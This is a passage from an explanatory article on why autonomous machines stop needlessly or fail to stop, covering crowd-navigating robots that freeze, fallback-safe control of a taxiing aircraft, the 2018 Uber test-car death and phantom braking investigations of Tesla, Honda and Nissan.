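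As a rough estimate, suppose each of the 500 successful runs takes one minute and a technician needs four minutes to check and restart the robot after a false alarm. Then 25 false alarms would add 100 minutes to 500 minutes of runs. At FIPER's 35% false-alarm rate, there would be 175 false alarms, and checking and restarting the robot would take 700 minutes, longer than the runs.

A stop may also leave the robot in a bad position. An arm that halts while pulling on tissue keeps pulling, whereas one that halts above an empty table can wait for help. Huang and colleagues leave recovery to future work. Some other robots combine a calibrated trigger with a fallback that the robot has planned in advance.

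## Robots in crowds and a taxiing aircraft: when caution leaves no good move

A robot can also stop needlessly when no monitor has raised an alarm. Its planner, the program that chooses its route, checks each possible move against predictions of what could go wrong. If the predictions are pessimistic enough, the planner rejects every move and the robot stays where it is. Researchers have traced such stops to worst-case assumptions about people and about the machine's own sensors.

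### The freezing robot problem

Suppose a robot has to cross a busy room. Its planner predicts where each person will be over the next few seconds, then looks for a route that stays clear of everyone. The simplest prediction is that people will keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. Any error in the estimated velocity then makes the predicted position less certain the further ahead the planner predicts. If the planner knows a woman's velocity only to within about 0.3 m/s, her predicted position is uncertain by 0.3 m after one second and by 1.5 m after five. Allowing twice the five-second error in every direction gives a circle 6 m across, and a few such circles can cover the whole room.

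*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) develops an argument that Trautman first made with Andreas Krause in 2010 about what they called the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes a pointless detour, even though a usable path typically exists. In the terms used for the warehouse cart, this is a nuisance stop, because the people really are there but the robot could have passed them safely.

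Trautman showed that better predictions work in a sparse crowd but can't solve the problem in general. Many researchers had already tried to improve them. Some built more detailed models of how individuals walk. Others held the uncertainty at a small fixed value, reasoning that the robot would soon take new measurements and plan again.

He first assumes that the planner knows exactly where everyone will walk. The cost of a route is its length plus penalties for colliding with anyone on those known paths. Each extra person takes up floor space, so the cost of the best route can only stay the same or rise. With enough people, no collision-free route is left. Uncertainty makes this worse because each person could be anywhere in a larger area.

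The planner treats a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder as a moving wall and sends the robot around it, or stops the robot if there is no way around. A human pedestrian would walk towards the row and expect it to open. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also says that a robot that does not anticipate cooperation will choose a highly evasive manoeuvre even if it knows everyone's path.

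In this argument, "perfect prediction" means knowing the paths people would take if the robot had no influence on them. It doesn't include the gap that may open when the robot approaches, because that depends on the route the robot chooses.

### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman's solution treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and assigns a probability to each combination of everyone's paths. The planner starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies their probabilities by a factor for every pair at every time step:

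1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h is about the closest that pedestrians come when they pass each other, and α is between 0.9 and 0.99. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two are in the same spot, 0.40 if they are h apart and 0.87 if they are 2h apart. Combinations that include a collision therefore become very improbable. In the most probable ones, the robot and the people each change course slightly. The planner picks the most probable combination, moves the robot one step along its path in that combination, and repeats the calculation with new measurements.

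Trautman first tested this on video filmed from above a doorway at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. In ten episodes, he gave the planner the same start and destination as a pedestrian who had walked through the crowd. Its routes averaged 370 pixels, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner that ignored cooperation. The uncooperative planner took the longer route in all ten episodes. It kept farther from people on average, but it produced the closest pass, at 8 pixels. A person's shoulders were about 13 pixels wide in the video.

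The people in the video were making room for a real pedestrian, so this test could show only that the planner predicted the gap. Testing whether people would make room for a robot required a real crowd.

### Lunchtime in a cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues sent a wheeled robot through a university cafeteria at lunchtime. It had to travel 6 m across an area of 20 m², and overhead cameras gave the planner the positions of the five people most likely to collide with it. An operator stayed within a few metres and stopped the robot if it came within 1 m of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. Those runs counted as unsafe. The team attempted around 800 runs over about three months and collected data on 488.

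They compared three planners that could steer freely. Two also predicted people's likely destinations, such as the pizza counter or the soda fountain.

| Models cooperation | Predicts destinations | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Yes | No | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Yes | Yes | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The raw percentages overstate how well the cooperative planners did, because more of their runs took place in thin crowds. The last column reweights their results to match the crowds that the uncooperative planner faced. After this adjustment, the best planner had half as many unsafe runs as the uncooperative one, compared with less than a third in the raw figures. This estimate is still rough, because the best planner made only five runs in the two densest groups, all of them unsafe.

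The adjusted figures still support Trautman's main claim. The planner in the second row was safer than the one in the first, even though its predictions of each individual were cruder.

The uncooperative planner's caution also created danger. When the planner found no safe path through the crowd, it tried to creep along the walls, but the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid collisions.

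A fourth planner could only drive straight ahead and adjust its speed. It predicted people's movements half a second ahead, the time the robot needed to stop, and rejected any speed at which the probability of a collision exceeded a threshold. The team had chosen the most aggressive threshold that was always safe. The robot never needed an emergency stop, but it moved extremely slowly once the density reached about 0.55 people per square metre, or 11 people in the area. In denser crowds it stood still until enough people had left.

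At most densities, the best cooperative planner crossed the room about as quickly as a person driving the robot by remote control. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all three steering planners consistently failed. Human drivers also found such crowds extremely difficult, but they never needed an emergency stop.

Trautman and colleagues add that people find a motionless robot hard to understand, because it might be switched off or waiting for them to move. Their cooperative robot turned on the spot while it looked for a gap. One customer moved round with it, always staying in front, which the researchers called the "robot dance".

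### If people do not make way

An objection to this approach is that it shifts some of the work of avoiding a collision, and some of the risk, to pedestrians. Trautman rejects the crudest version, in which the planner assumes people will give way to any route the robot takes, warning that it would make the robot overaggressive and potentially dangerous. In his model, nobody has priority, and the planner can revise its initial assumption based on new measurements. If a man keeps walking straight ahead, the planner lowers the probability that he will yield and steers the robot around him.

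The robot gets closer to him during that correction. Cooperation also depends on people noticing the robot. The first version, with a laptop on top and a camera about 90 cm from the floor, was nearly invisible to customers in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre. The team built it up to roughly the shape of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face. This helped, but someone who is blind or looking at a phone could still miss it.

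Even with the best planner, about one run in five counted as unsafe under the operator's rule. Some of the operator's stops may have been unneeded, since the operator acted before any contact and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The operator's presence probably affected how the crowd behaved, as the researchers acknowledge. A robot working alone would have no one to stop it, and people might give it less room.

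*Frozone* (2020) presents a method for reducing freezing that doesn't assume people will cooperate. The method identifies pedestrians whose predicted movements could trap the robot, marks the area they are likely to block, and steers the robot away from it early. It is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre. Beyond a certain density, it is still difficult to avoid freezing completely unless people cooperate.

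### A camera that fails in the rain

Worst-case assumptions about a machine's own sensors can be just as restrictive. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway at about 5 m/s. It had to stay within 6 m of the centreline. A neural network, trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the line. In all 20 demonstration runs, rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates immediately got worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

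Engineers often protect a machine with a safety filter, a program that changes the controller's commands only as much as needed to keep the machine in a safe range of states. Sinha and colleagues object that existing filters either assume the position estimate is always accurate enough or never trust a learned component. The position estimate is not accurate enough in the rain, and never trusting a learned component is much too conservative for an aircraft that needs the network to find the centreline.

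Their alternative assumes the network's error is within a stated limit and checks for signs that the error has exceeded it. For the aircraft, the limit was 1.3 m in position and 7° in heading. While the error stays within this limit, the controller allows for any error up to that size.

The error limits can't be very generous, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the camera fails and the aircraft brakes evenly to a stop in five seconds, which takes 12.5 m. If its estimated position and heading were wrong by the full limits of 1.3 m and 7°, it could end up 2.8 m to one side of where the controller expected. To stay on the runway, it must be within about 3.2 m of the centreline when the camera fails. If both limits were doubled, it would have to be within 0.4 m. If they were slightly larger still, no position on the runway would be safe, and the aircraft would freeze like the robot in the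 crowd. Smaller limits allow freer driving, but the estimate will exceed them more often, causing more stops.

### Keeping a way out

The controller can rely on a fallback only if it leaves the machine somewhere safe. Sinha and colleagues define a recovery set as a group of states in which the machine can remain safe using only the sensors that still work. For the aircraft, this means standing still on the runway, and for a delivery drone it could mean sitting on the ground anywhere except on a road.

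The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Each time, Fallback-Safe MPC makes two plans that must begin with the same action. One continues the task. The other must reach the recovery set without the camera, despite any estimation error within the limit and any disturbance, such as wind, that the designers have allowed for.

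After that first action, the machine is therefore one step into a workable fallback plan. If the alarm comes next, the machine follows the rest of that plan, which began from the last position estimate the controller trusted. The controller cannot choose a normal move that would leave the machine without a fallback, so the machine sometimes has to drive or fly more cautiously even when nothing is wrong.

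In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road and could make an emergency landing on either side. A baseline controller flew normally and searched for a fallback only after its vision failed, too late to avoid coming down on the road. The Fallback-Safe drone slowed down before the road and crossed only after finding a plan that would let it land on the far side. In another simulation, a baseline controller designed as if vision would always work crashed while landing. The Fallback-Safe drone broke off the landing and climbed to a safe height.

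These tests used a perfect monitor that knew the true error at every moment. They isolate the benefit of planning a fallback in advance, but the few illustrative flights are too few to estimate a success rate. The drone's slower approach to the road delayed its task, but Sinha and colleagues do not report by how much.

### An alarm for errors that affect control

The aircraft had a more realistic monitor. A second neural network learned to compress and reconstruct clear-weather images. It reconstructs unfamiliar images less accurately, so its reconstruction error serves as the alarm score. Similar novelty scores raised many false alarms in robot arms, but here the researchers chose the threshold differently. In each calibration run, they recorded the score when the position or heading error first exceeded its limit. An unfamiliar image should therefore stop the aircraft only if its score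 is high enough to suggest that the estimate is unreliable.

This is conformal calibration on failures instead of successes, so it limits missed conditions, not false alarms. If N calibration runs exceed the limit, the chance of missing a new failure of the same kind is at most:

δ + 1/(N + 1)

The designers choose δ. To keep the total at 5% without leaving the alarm on all the time, they need at least 20 such runs. Sinha and colleagues made 100 calibration runs, and the simulator introduced bad conditions in about a third of them. Calibration required far less data than the 40,000 images used to train the network.

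They then made 900 test runs. The rate of missed failures stayed within the guarantee at every setting they tried, and false alarms were close to zero even when the allowed miss rate was as low as 5%. When the allowed miss rate was 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Sinha and colleagues give no completion rate, but about two-thirds of the runs had no bad conditions, and with so few false alarms, nearly all of those could presumably continue.

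More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have run off the runway. This means up to a fifth of the stops were unneeded, even though there were almost no false alarms. Most of the unneeded stops were probably nuisance stops, in which the error exceeded its limit but the aircraft would have stayed on the runway anyway. The researchers suggest that future monitors should try to detect only errors that lead to a failure.

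Because of the base-rate problem, unneeded stops would make up a larger share if bad conditions were rarer than in the simulator.

As with the robot arms, the guarantee holds only in conditions like those used for calibration. The simulator covered seven kinds of image degradation, including darkness, rain and snow. It did not include glare from a low sun, so the miss rate in glare could be much higher.

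Once the fallback starts, the aircraft can't return to normal driving, so a short rain shower would end the trip. The recovery set also counts the aircraft as safe whenever it is stopped on the runway, because the simulation has no other traffic. At a working airport, another aircraft might be about to land there.

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues later added a second, slower check, in which a large language model reasons about anomalies that a fast detector flags. The controller keeps several fallback plans available until the model responds.

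### Relying on cooperation or on an error limit

Neither remedy could replace the other. A better sensor alarm would not free the robot in the cafeteria, because the people in its way are really there. Relying on others to make room would not help the aircraft, because its problem is an unreliable camera.

They also differ in what happens when their assumptions are wrong. Sinha and colleagues limit how often their monitor misses a failure, at least in familiar conditions, and prepare a fallback for when it detects one. Trautman's planner has no comparable limit on how often people fail to make way, and if the robot doesn't adjust in time, a pedestrian may be hurt.

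A robot could combine the two approaches by relying on cooperation only while it can still stop if nobody moves. This is fairly easy at 0.3 m/s, the top speed of the cafeteria's forward-only planner, because the robot could stop within 15 cm. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 m even when braking hard, so it has to start braking well before it is clear whether a pedestrian will give way.

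## The 2018 Uber test-car death: braking held back to avoid false alarms

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. Uber had programmed the car to hold back emergency braking, partly because false alarms could make it brake or swerve hard for no reason. The main account of the crash is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

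### Detected but not recognised

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m ahead and walking across the road from the left. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. She was not at a crosswalk, and Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing anywhere else, although the company's training for test operators covered jaywalkers.

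Instead, the software switched between classifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", its label for an unknown object. At each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was. Once it had tracked a vehicle or bicycle for a moment, it predicted that the object would continue along its own lane.

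| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Static, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle or other, alternating | Static, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Static, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Static, partly in the car's path; the car plans to steer round her |
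| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed somewhat because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction, not because of Herzberg. It hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published two months after the crash, had reported that the software recognised the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact instead of 1.2.

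For the first 4.4 seconds, the software failed to predict the collision, so Uber's rules for emergency braking did not apply. Once it did predict a collision, those rules delayed braking for most of the time left before impact.

### The one-second delay

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which braking changes) above 5 m/s³. Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road.

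In the next step, which NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* calls action suppression, the car held back its planned braking for one second while the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over at any time during that second, but the car did not signal that the suppression had begun. The alert came when the second was over, 0.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* incorrectly reported that it came at the same time as the suppression.

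Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because the software, still in development, might detect a nonexistent hazard and make an unnecessary extreme manoeuvre. In November 2018, employees told Business Insider that the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for moving objects, and that the car would then stop or call for remote assistance. Uber denied this and said that the car stopped for actual branches in the road.

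Like the warehouse cart with its persistence requirement, Uber's car waited before reacting. The cart stops if the danger is still there after the wait, but Uber's car braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision without exceeding its limits on deceleration (7 m/s²) and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes (5 m/s³). Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

This condition was hard to meet. If a stationary object appears 28 m ahead of a car travelling at 45 mph, stopping in time requires about 7.2 m/s², just over the limit, so the delay begins. A second later the object is 8 m away, and stopping would require about 26 m/s², well over twice the Volvo's maximum braking. With a real hazard, the car would therefore brake hard only if the danger had eased during the delay, for example because a pedestrian had walked nearly clear.

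### No hard braking to soften a crash

The second restriction kept the car from braking hard just to make a collision less severe. The NTSB's reports give no separate reason for this rule. According to the preliminary report, Uber said more generally that it had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control to reduce the potential for "erratic vehicle behavior", and that it relied on the operator to act.

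Several engineers gave a fuller argument in an internal email that Business Insider viewed. They wrote that emergency manoeuvres were themselves dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. This is the risk that stopping causes an accident, the q in the cost rule. Uber's crash records make this risk plausible. Its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. However, the NTSB does not report how many of these 25 followed hard braking.

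The risk of being hit from behind also depends on whether another vehicle is following. A commentary, *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, suggests that a car could brake on weaker evidence of an obstacle when the road behind is clear and require stronger evidence when another vehicle is close behind. Uber's fixed limits did not take traffic behind the car into account.

The rule also did not account for the benefit of a slower impact. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg. By a rough calculation, constant braking at 7 m/s² from that point would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph, and the energy of the impact by about 80%. It would also have delayed the car by about 0.4 seconds, which might have let her get clear, since she was crossing from the left and the damage was slightly to the right of the car's centre.

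But Uber's jerk limit ruled out braking that suddenly. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up from zero to 7 m/s², which is longer than the car had left. With that limit in place, the car would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph even if Uber had removed the one-second delay and let it brake just to soften the crash.

The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system that its developers expect to make errors. It objected to combining this delay with a rule that stopped the system from braking to soften a crash, and to doing so without enough other protection.

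### Volvo's own braking system

The Volvo came with a factory-installed forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that this was because Volvo's systems were incompatible with Uber's, and did not cite false alarms. They said the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and would probably misinterpret each other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize one system's command if both told it to brake.

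Press reports often confused the disabling of Volvo's automatic braking with Uber's restrictions on its own system. Fortune (2018) reported in May that the car's automatic braking system "was disabled", which could describe either system. Streetsblog California's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* said that Volvo's software had detected her, but it was Uber's software that had done so.

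| Restriction | Effect | Reason given | After the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's one-second delay | Held back braking after the software detected an emergency | False alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres | Uber removed it |
| Uber's braking limits | Limited braking to 7 m/s² and jerk to 5 m/s³, with no hard braking just to soften a crash | Erratic behaviour; the operator would intervene | Uber allowed braking to soften a crash and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ |
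| Deactivation of Volvo's system | Removed a separate warning and automatic braking | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands | Uber kept Volvo's system on and changed its own radar frequency |

Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 versions of the crash, slightly varying Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the simulated car slowed enough in 17 versions for Herzberg to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

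These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the simulated system performed slightly better than its specifications. Those specifications covered pedestrians at car speeds up to 43 mph and a speed reduction of up to 28 mph, so a car travelling at 43 mph would slow only to 15 mph.

Independent tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, support the general conclusion. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The NTSB concluded that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the one it had replaced.

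### One operator as the fallback

Uber's design left the most urgent situations to a human operator. She had to watch the road with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake, and also record unusual events on a tablet. A second person in the passenger seat had done the recording until autumn 2017, when Uber switched to one operator per car. Uber said the tablet had made the task simpler and the change let it put more test cars on the road.

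The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. On her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. This time she looked down for about five seconds and looked up one second before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

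An earlier alert from the car would not have helped much. The operator began to steer about one second after she looked up. If the car had alerted her when the software recognised the emergency, the same reaction time would have left her 0.2 seconds to brake. An operator could make up for the suppressed braking only by noticing the danger well before the software recognised it.

The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough, usually because it rarely fails. Research in aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring has found that people are poor at monitoring automation, and worse at detecting failures when they are rare. She had completed the route in autonomous mode 73 times. Removing her colleague gave her more to do and took away someone who might have noticed Herzberg or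 told her to put the phone away.

Uber had already found 18 operators breaking its policy on phone use between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video unless someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

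According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving unit had a technical safety team but no separate operational safety division or safety manager. In its final report, the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

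### Evidence of commercial pressure

Most of the evidence that Uber restricted braking to make rides more comfortable or to meet a deadline comes from journalists, who relied on anonymous employees and internal documents. The NTSB did not find that Uber restricted braking for either reason. The clearest official evidence of a commercial motive is Uber's statement that using one operator per car allowed it to run more cars.

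Business Insider spoke to seven current and former employees. According to emails it viewed, a member of the product team sent engineers a document in November 2017 that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a planned year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own, arguing that emergency manoeuvres were dangerous. A few weeks later, the engineers restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not to brake hard.

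Employees also said that the unit's leaders wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, with a smooth ride around April 2018 because they feared he might close the unit. Matousek and Bort reported in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that this wish partly motivated the decision to turn off emergency braking.

The two-day gap suggests that the comfort target may have influenced the braking decision, but it doesn't show that it did. The engineers' safety reason is consistent with what Uber later told the NTSB about false alarms. Fewer false alarms make a car both less likely to be rear-ended and more comfortable, so either motive would have led to the same setting. The staffing decision is harder to explain on safety grounds, because the engineers' argument depended on an alert operator and Uber had just removed the second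 person from the car.

Other reports describe pressure to move quickly. Two anonymous Uber sources told The Information that the company had made the braking system less sensitive to unidentified objects, according to Streetsblog California. In March 2018, Fortune cited a New York Times report that Uber planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December. Business Insider reported that Uber's total test distance rose from one million miles in September 2017 to more than three million by the time of the crash.

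Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) describes an email in which Robbie Miller, an operations manager, complained about poorly trained or vetted operators and asked Uber to put a second person back in each car.

According to Business Insider, Uber later acknowledged in a safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". One was the number of miles driven without human help, which could make operators reluctant to take over. Some employees also blamed the bonuses Uber paid for reaching milestones quickly. Uber said that only a few people had received them and that it had ended them.

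Public reporting rules can create a similar incentive. California requires companies to report each year how often their test cars' automated systems disengage. The NTSB cites the researchers Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk, who argue that this could encourage a company to raise the threshold for disengaging, so that its cars look better while operating closer to their limits.

### Uber's changes and the rerun

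Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in every car again and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. Its internal audit had recommended an independent automatic braking system, and Uber now left Volvo's system on.

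Uber shortened the one-second delay in stages, checking the effects, before removing it. It told the NTSB that this had not increased false alarms or the hard braking they caused. But Uber had also changed other parts of the software and was now driving the cars much more slowly. A car braking at 7 m/s² can stop in about 9 m from 25 mph, compared with 29 m from 45 mph, so at the lower speed its software doesn't have to assess objects from as far away. The result doesn't show that Uber could have removed the delay safely at the speeds it used in Tempe.

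The new software also kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and accounted for the possibility that pedestrians would cross outside crosswalks. At the NTSB's request, Uber ran a September 2018 version on the sensor data from the crash. In this simulation, the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path, began braking with more than four seconds left, and avoided the crash.

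With that much warning, the car could have stopped in time by braking at only about 2.5 m/s². This was far below Uber's old limit, so better recognition would have avoided both emergency braking and the original delay. But the simulation could not show how often the new software would brake unnecessarily, because it covered a single event in which the car needed to stop.

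## Phantom braking in passenger cars and the drivers who switch the system off

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a car when a crash looks imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. It is standard on almost all new cars in the United States. Owners call it phantom braking when AEB brakes hard for no reason the driver can see. Most drivers leave the system on, but Uber switched off Volvo's version in its test cars.

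### How the car decides to brake

A forward-facing camera, a radar or both track what is ahead. Software calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance to an object by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car travelling at 62 mph (100 km/h) and 55 m from a stationary lorry is two seconds from hitting it. The car sounds a warning when the time to collision falls below one threshold and brakes when it falls below a second, lower one.

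The arithmetic is easy, but the software also has to establish that the object is solid and in the car's path. Many car radars measure distance and speed well but height poorly, so a steel bridge overhead or a metal plate on the road can return much the same echo as a stopped car. A camera captures shapes, but the software has to infer distance from them, and a dark shadow across the lane can look like an obstacle. On a bend, a car parked at the outer kerb is straight ahead until the driver follows the curve. Braking in any of these cases is a false alarm, because no collision was coming. Braking for a vehicle that is slowing to turn off the road and will be gone in a second is closer to a nuisance stop.

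The crudest remedy is to discard radar echoes from stationary objects. Bridges, signs and guard rails far outnumber stopped vehicles on a motorway, so this removes many false alarms. It can also make the system miss a lorry that has broken down in the lane.

Carmakers can instead require the camera and the radar to agree. As with FIPER's two signals in robot arms, this leads to more missed detections. If each sensor recognises 95% of stopped cars, and their misses are independent, both recognise about 90%.

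Another option is to brake late, when the evidence is stronger and the driver has had more time to act. A car that can brake at 9 m/s² has to start 0.6 seconds before impact to stop from 25 mph, and 1.5 seconds before impact to stop from 62 mph. Swerving 2 m sideways takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, if the driver steers hard enough to produce 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Below roughly 36 mph, the system can therefore wait until the driver can no longer steer clear and still stop in time. Above that speed, it has to either brake while the driver may be about to change lanes or brake too late to do more than reduce the severity of the crash.

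Staged braking starts gently and brakes fully only if the danger persists. Suppose a car at 62 mph brakes at 3 m/s² for one second before it brakes fully. A false alarm that clears up within that second slows the car by about 7 mph, which is unpleasant but much less likely to surprise the driver behind. To stop in time for a real obstacle, however, the car has to start braking 2.2 seconds before impact instead of 1.5, and the obstacle is harder to identify from further away.

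### The investigations of Tesla, Honda and Nissan

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigates possible defects in two steps. It begins with a preliminary evaluation and must follow it with an engineering analysis before it can demand a recall.

| Cars | Number covered | Complaints to NHTSA | Reports from all sources, without duplicates | Alleged crashes | Status in late 2026 |
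|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | 1,182 | 25,900 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 without a recall |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–22, and Accord, 2018–22 | About 3 million | 1,294 | 2,876 | 47 | Engineering analysis since April 2024 |
| Honda Insight, 2019–22, and Passport, 2019–23 | 295,125 | 106 | 475 | 3 | Engineering analysis since January 2025 |

The Tesla investigation is the best-known case of phantom braking. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the cars slowed unexpectedly only while adaptive cruise control or one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems was on. The investigation did not concern emergency braking. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at motorway speeds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and no car stopped completely or left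 its lane.

Tesla had stopped using radar in these cars in mid-2021 and relied on cameras alone. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data was consistent with that change. This would make sense if the radar had been filtering out some of the camera's mistakes. But complaints also rose with publicity, including news of a recall and of the investigation itself. Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the case because it saw little demonstrated hazard, but added that this was not a finding that no defect existed.

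Honda's case did concern emergency braking. The first notice, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022), covered 1.7 million CR-Vs and Accords, with 278 complaints and six alleged crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation in April 2024, it had 1,294 complaints from owners, 31 alleging a crash and 50 an injury. Reports from Honda and other sources brought the totals to 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. Carrier Management (2024) reported 2,876 consumer complaints, but that is probably the total from all sources.

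Honda suggested that some customers did not properly understand the system and its limits. Many owners told the agency that dealers could not reproduce the fault or had called it normal operation. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) records the same explanation from Honda, and the same complaints about dealers, for the Insight and the Passport. Both accounts could be true, because a system can work as intended and still brake for a car that is turning off the road, and a dealer on a short test drive is unlikely to encounter an event that occurs once in several thousand miles.

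Owners first sued Honda over phantom braking in 2018, and after more than eight years the case had narrowed to the 2017–19 CR-V and the 2018–20 Accord. Honda conceded that its braking system was imperfect but argued that it was not legally defective and that the owner's manuals described its limits. Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda* reports that the jury agreed with Honda. In July 2026 Honda nevertheless announced new braking software for the same model years, calling it a product update and not a recall. *Product Update* (Blank, 2026), the notice to dealers, attributed the unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues".

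In September 2019 NHTSA opened an investigation of phantom braking in about 553,000 Nissan Rogue SUVs from 2017 and 2018, with reports of 14 crashes and five injuries. Nissan had already told dealers that railway crossings, bridges and low-hanging traffic lights could set off the braking.

### What the complaint counts leave out

None of these figures is a rate. To calculate one, the agency would need to know how many miles the cars drove, how often they braked correctly, and how many false activations nobody reported. The Tesla file suggests that the last number is large, because Tesla's own records held about 22 reports for every complaint that reached NHTSA. The share of cars with a reported problem was 0.17% counting only the agency's complaints and 3.7% counting all sources.

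The number of complaints is also a poor guide to harm. The share of cars with a report was nearly 40 times as high for Tesla as for the CR-V and Accord, yet Tesla's reports included no crashes, while about 1.6% of the Honda reports alleged one. Tesla may collect complaints more thoroughly, and a car that slows by 10 mph under cruise control gives the driver behind more time to react than one that brakes as hard as it can.

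The benefits are easier to measure, because police record crashes and researchers can compare cars with and without AEB. The largest US comparison comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. In its 2025 results, which covered 98 million vehicles, AEB cut the rate at which cars rear-ended other vehicles by about half. The reduction was 46% for cars from 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023.

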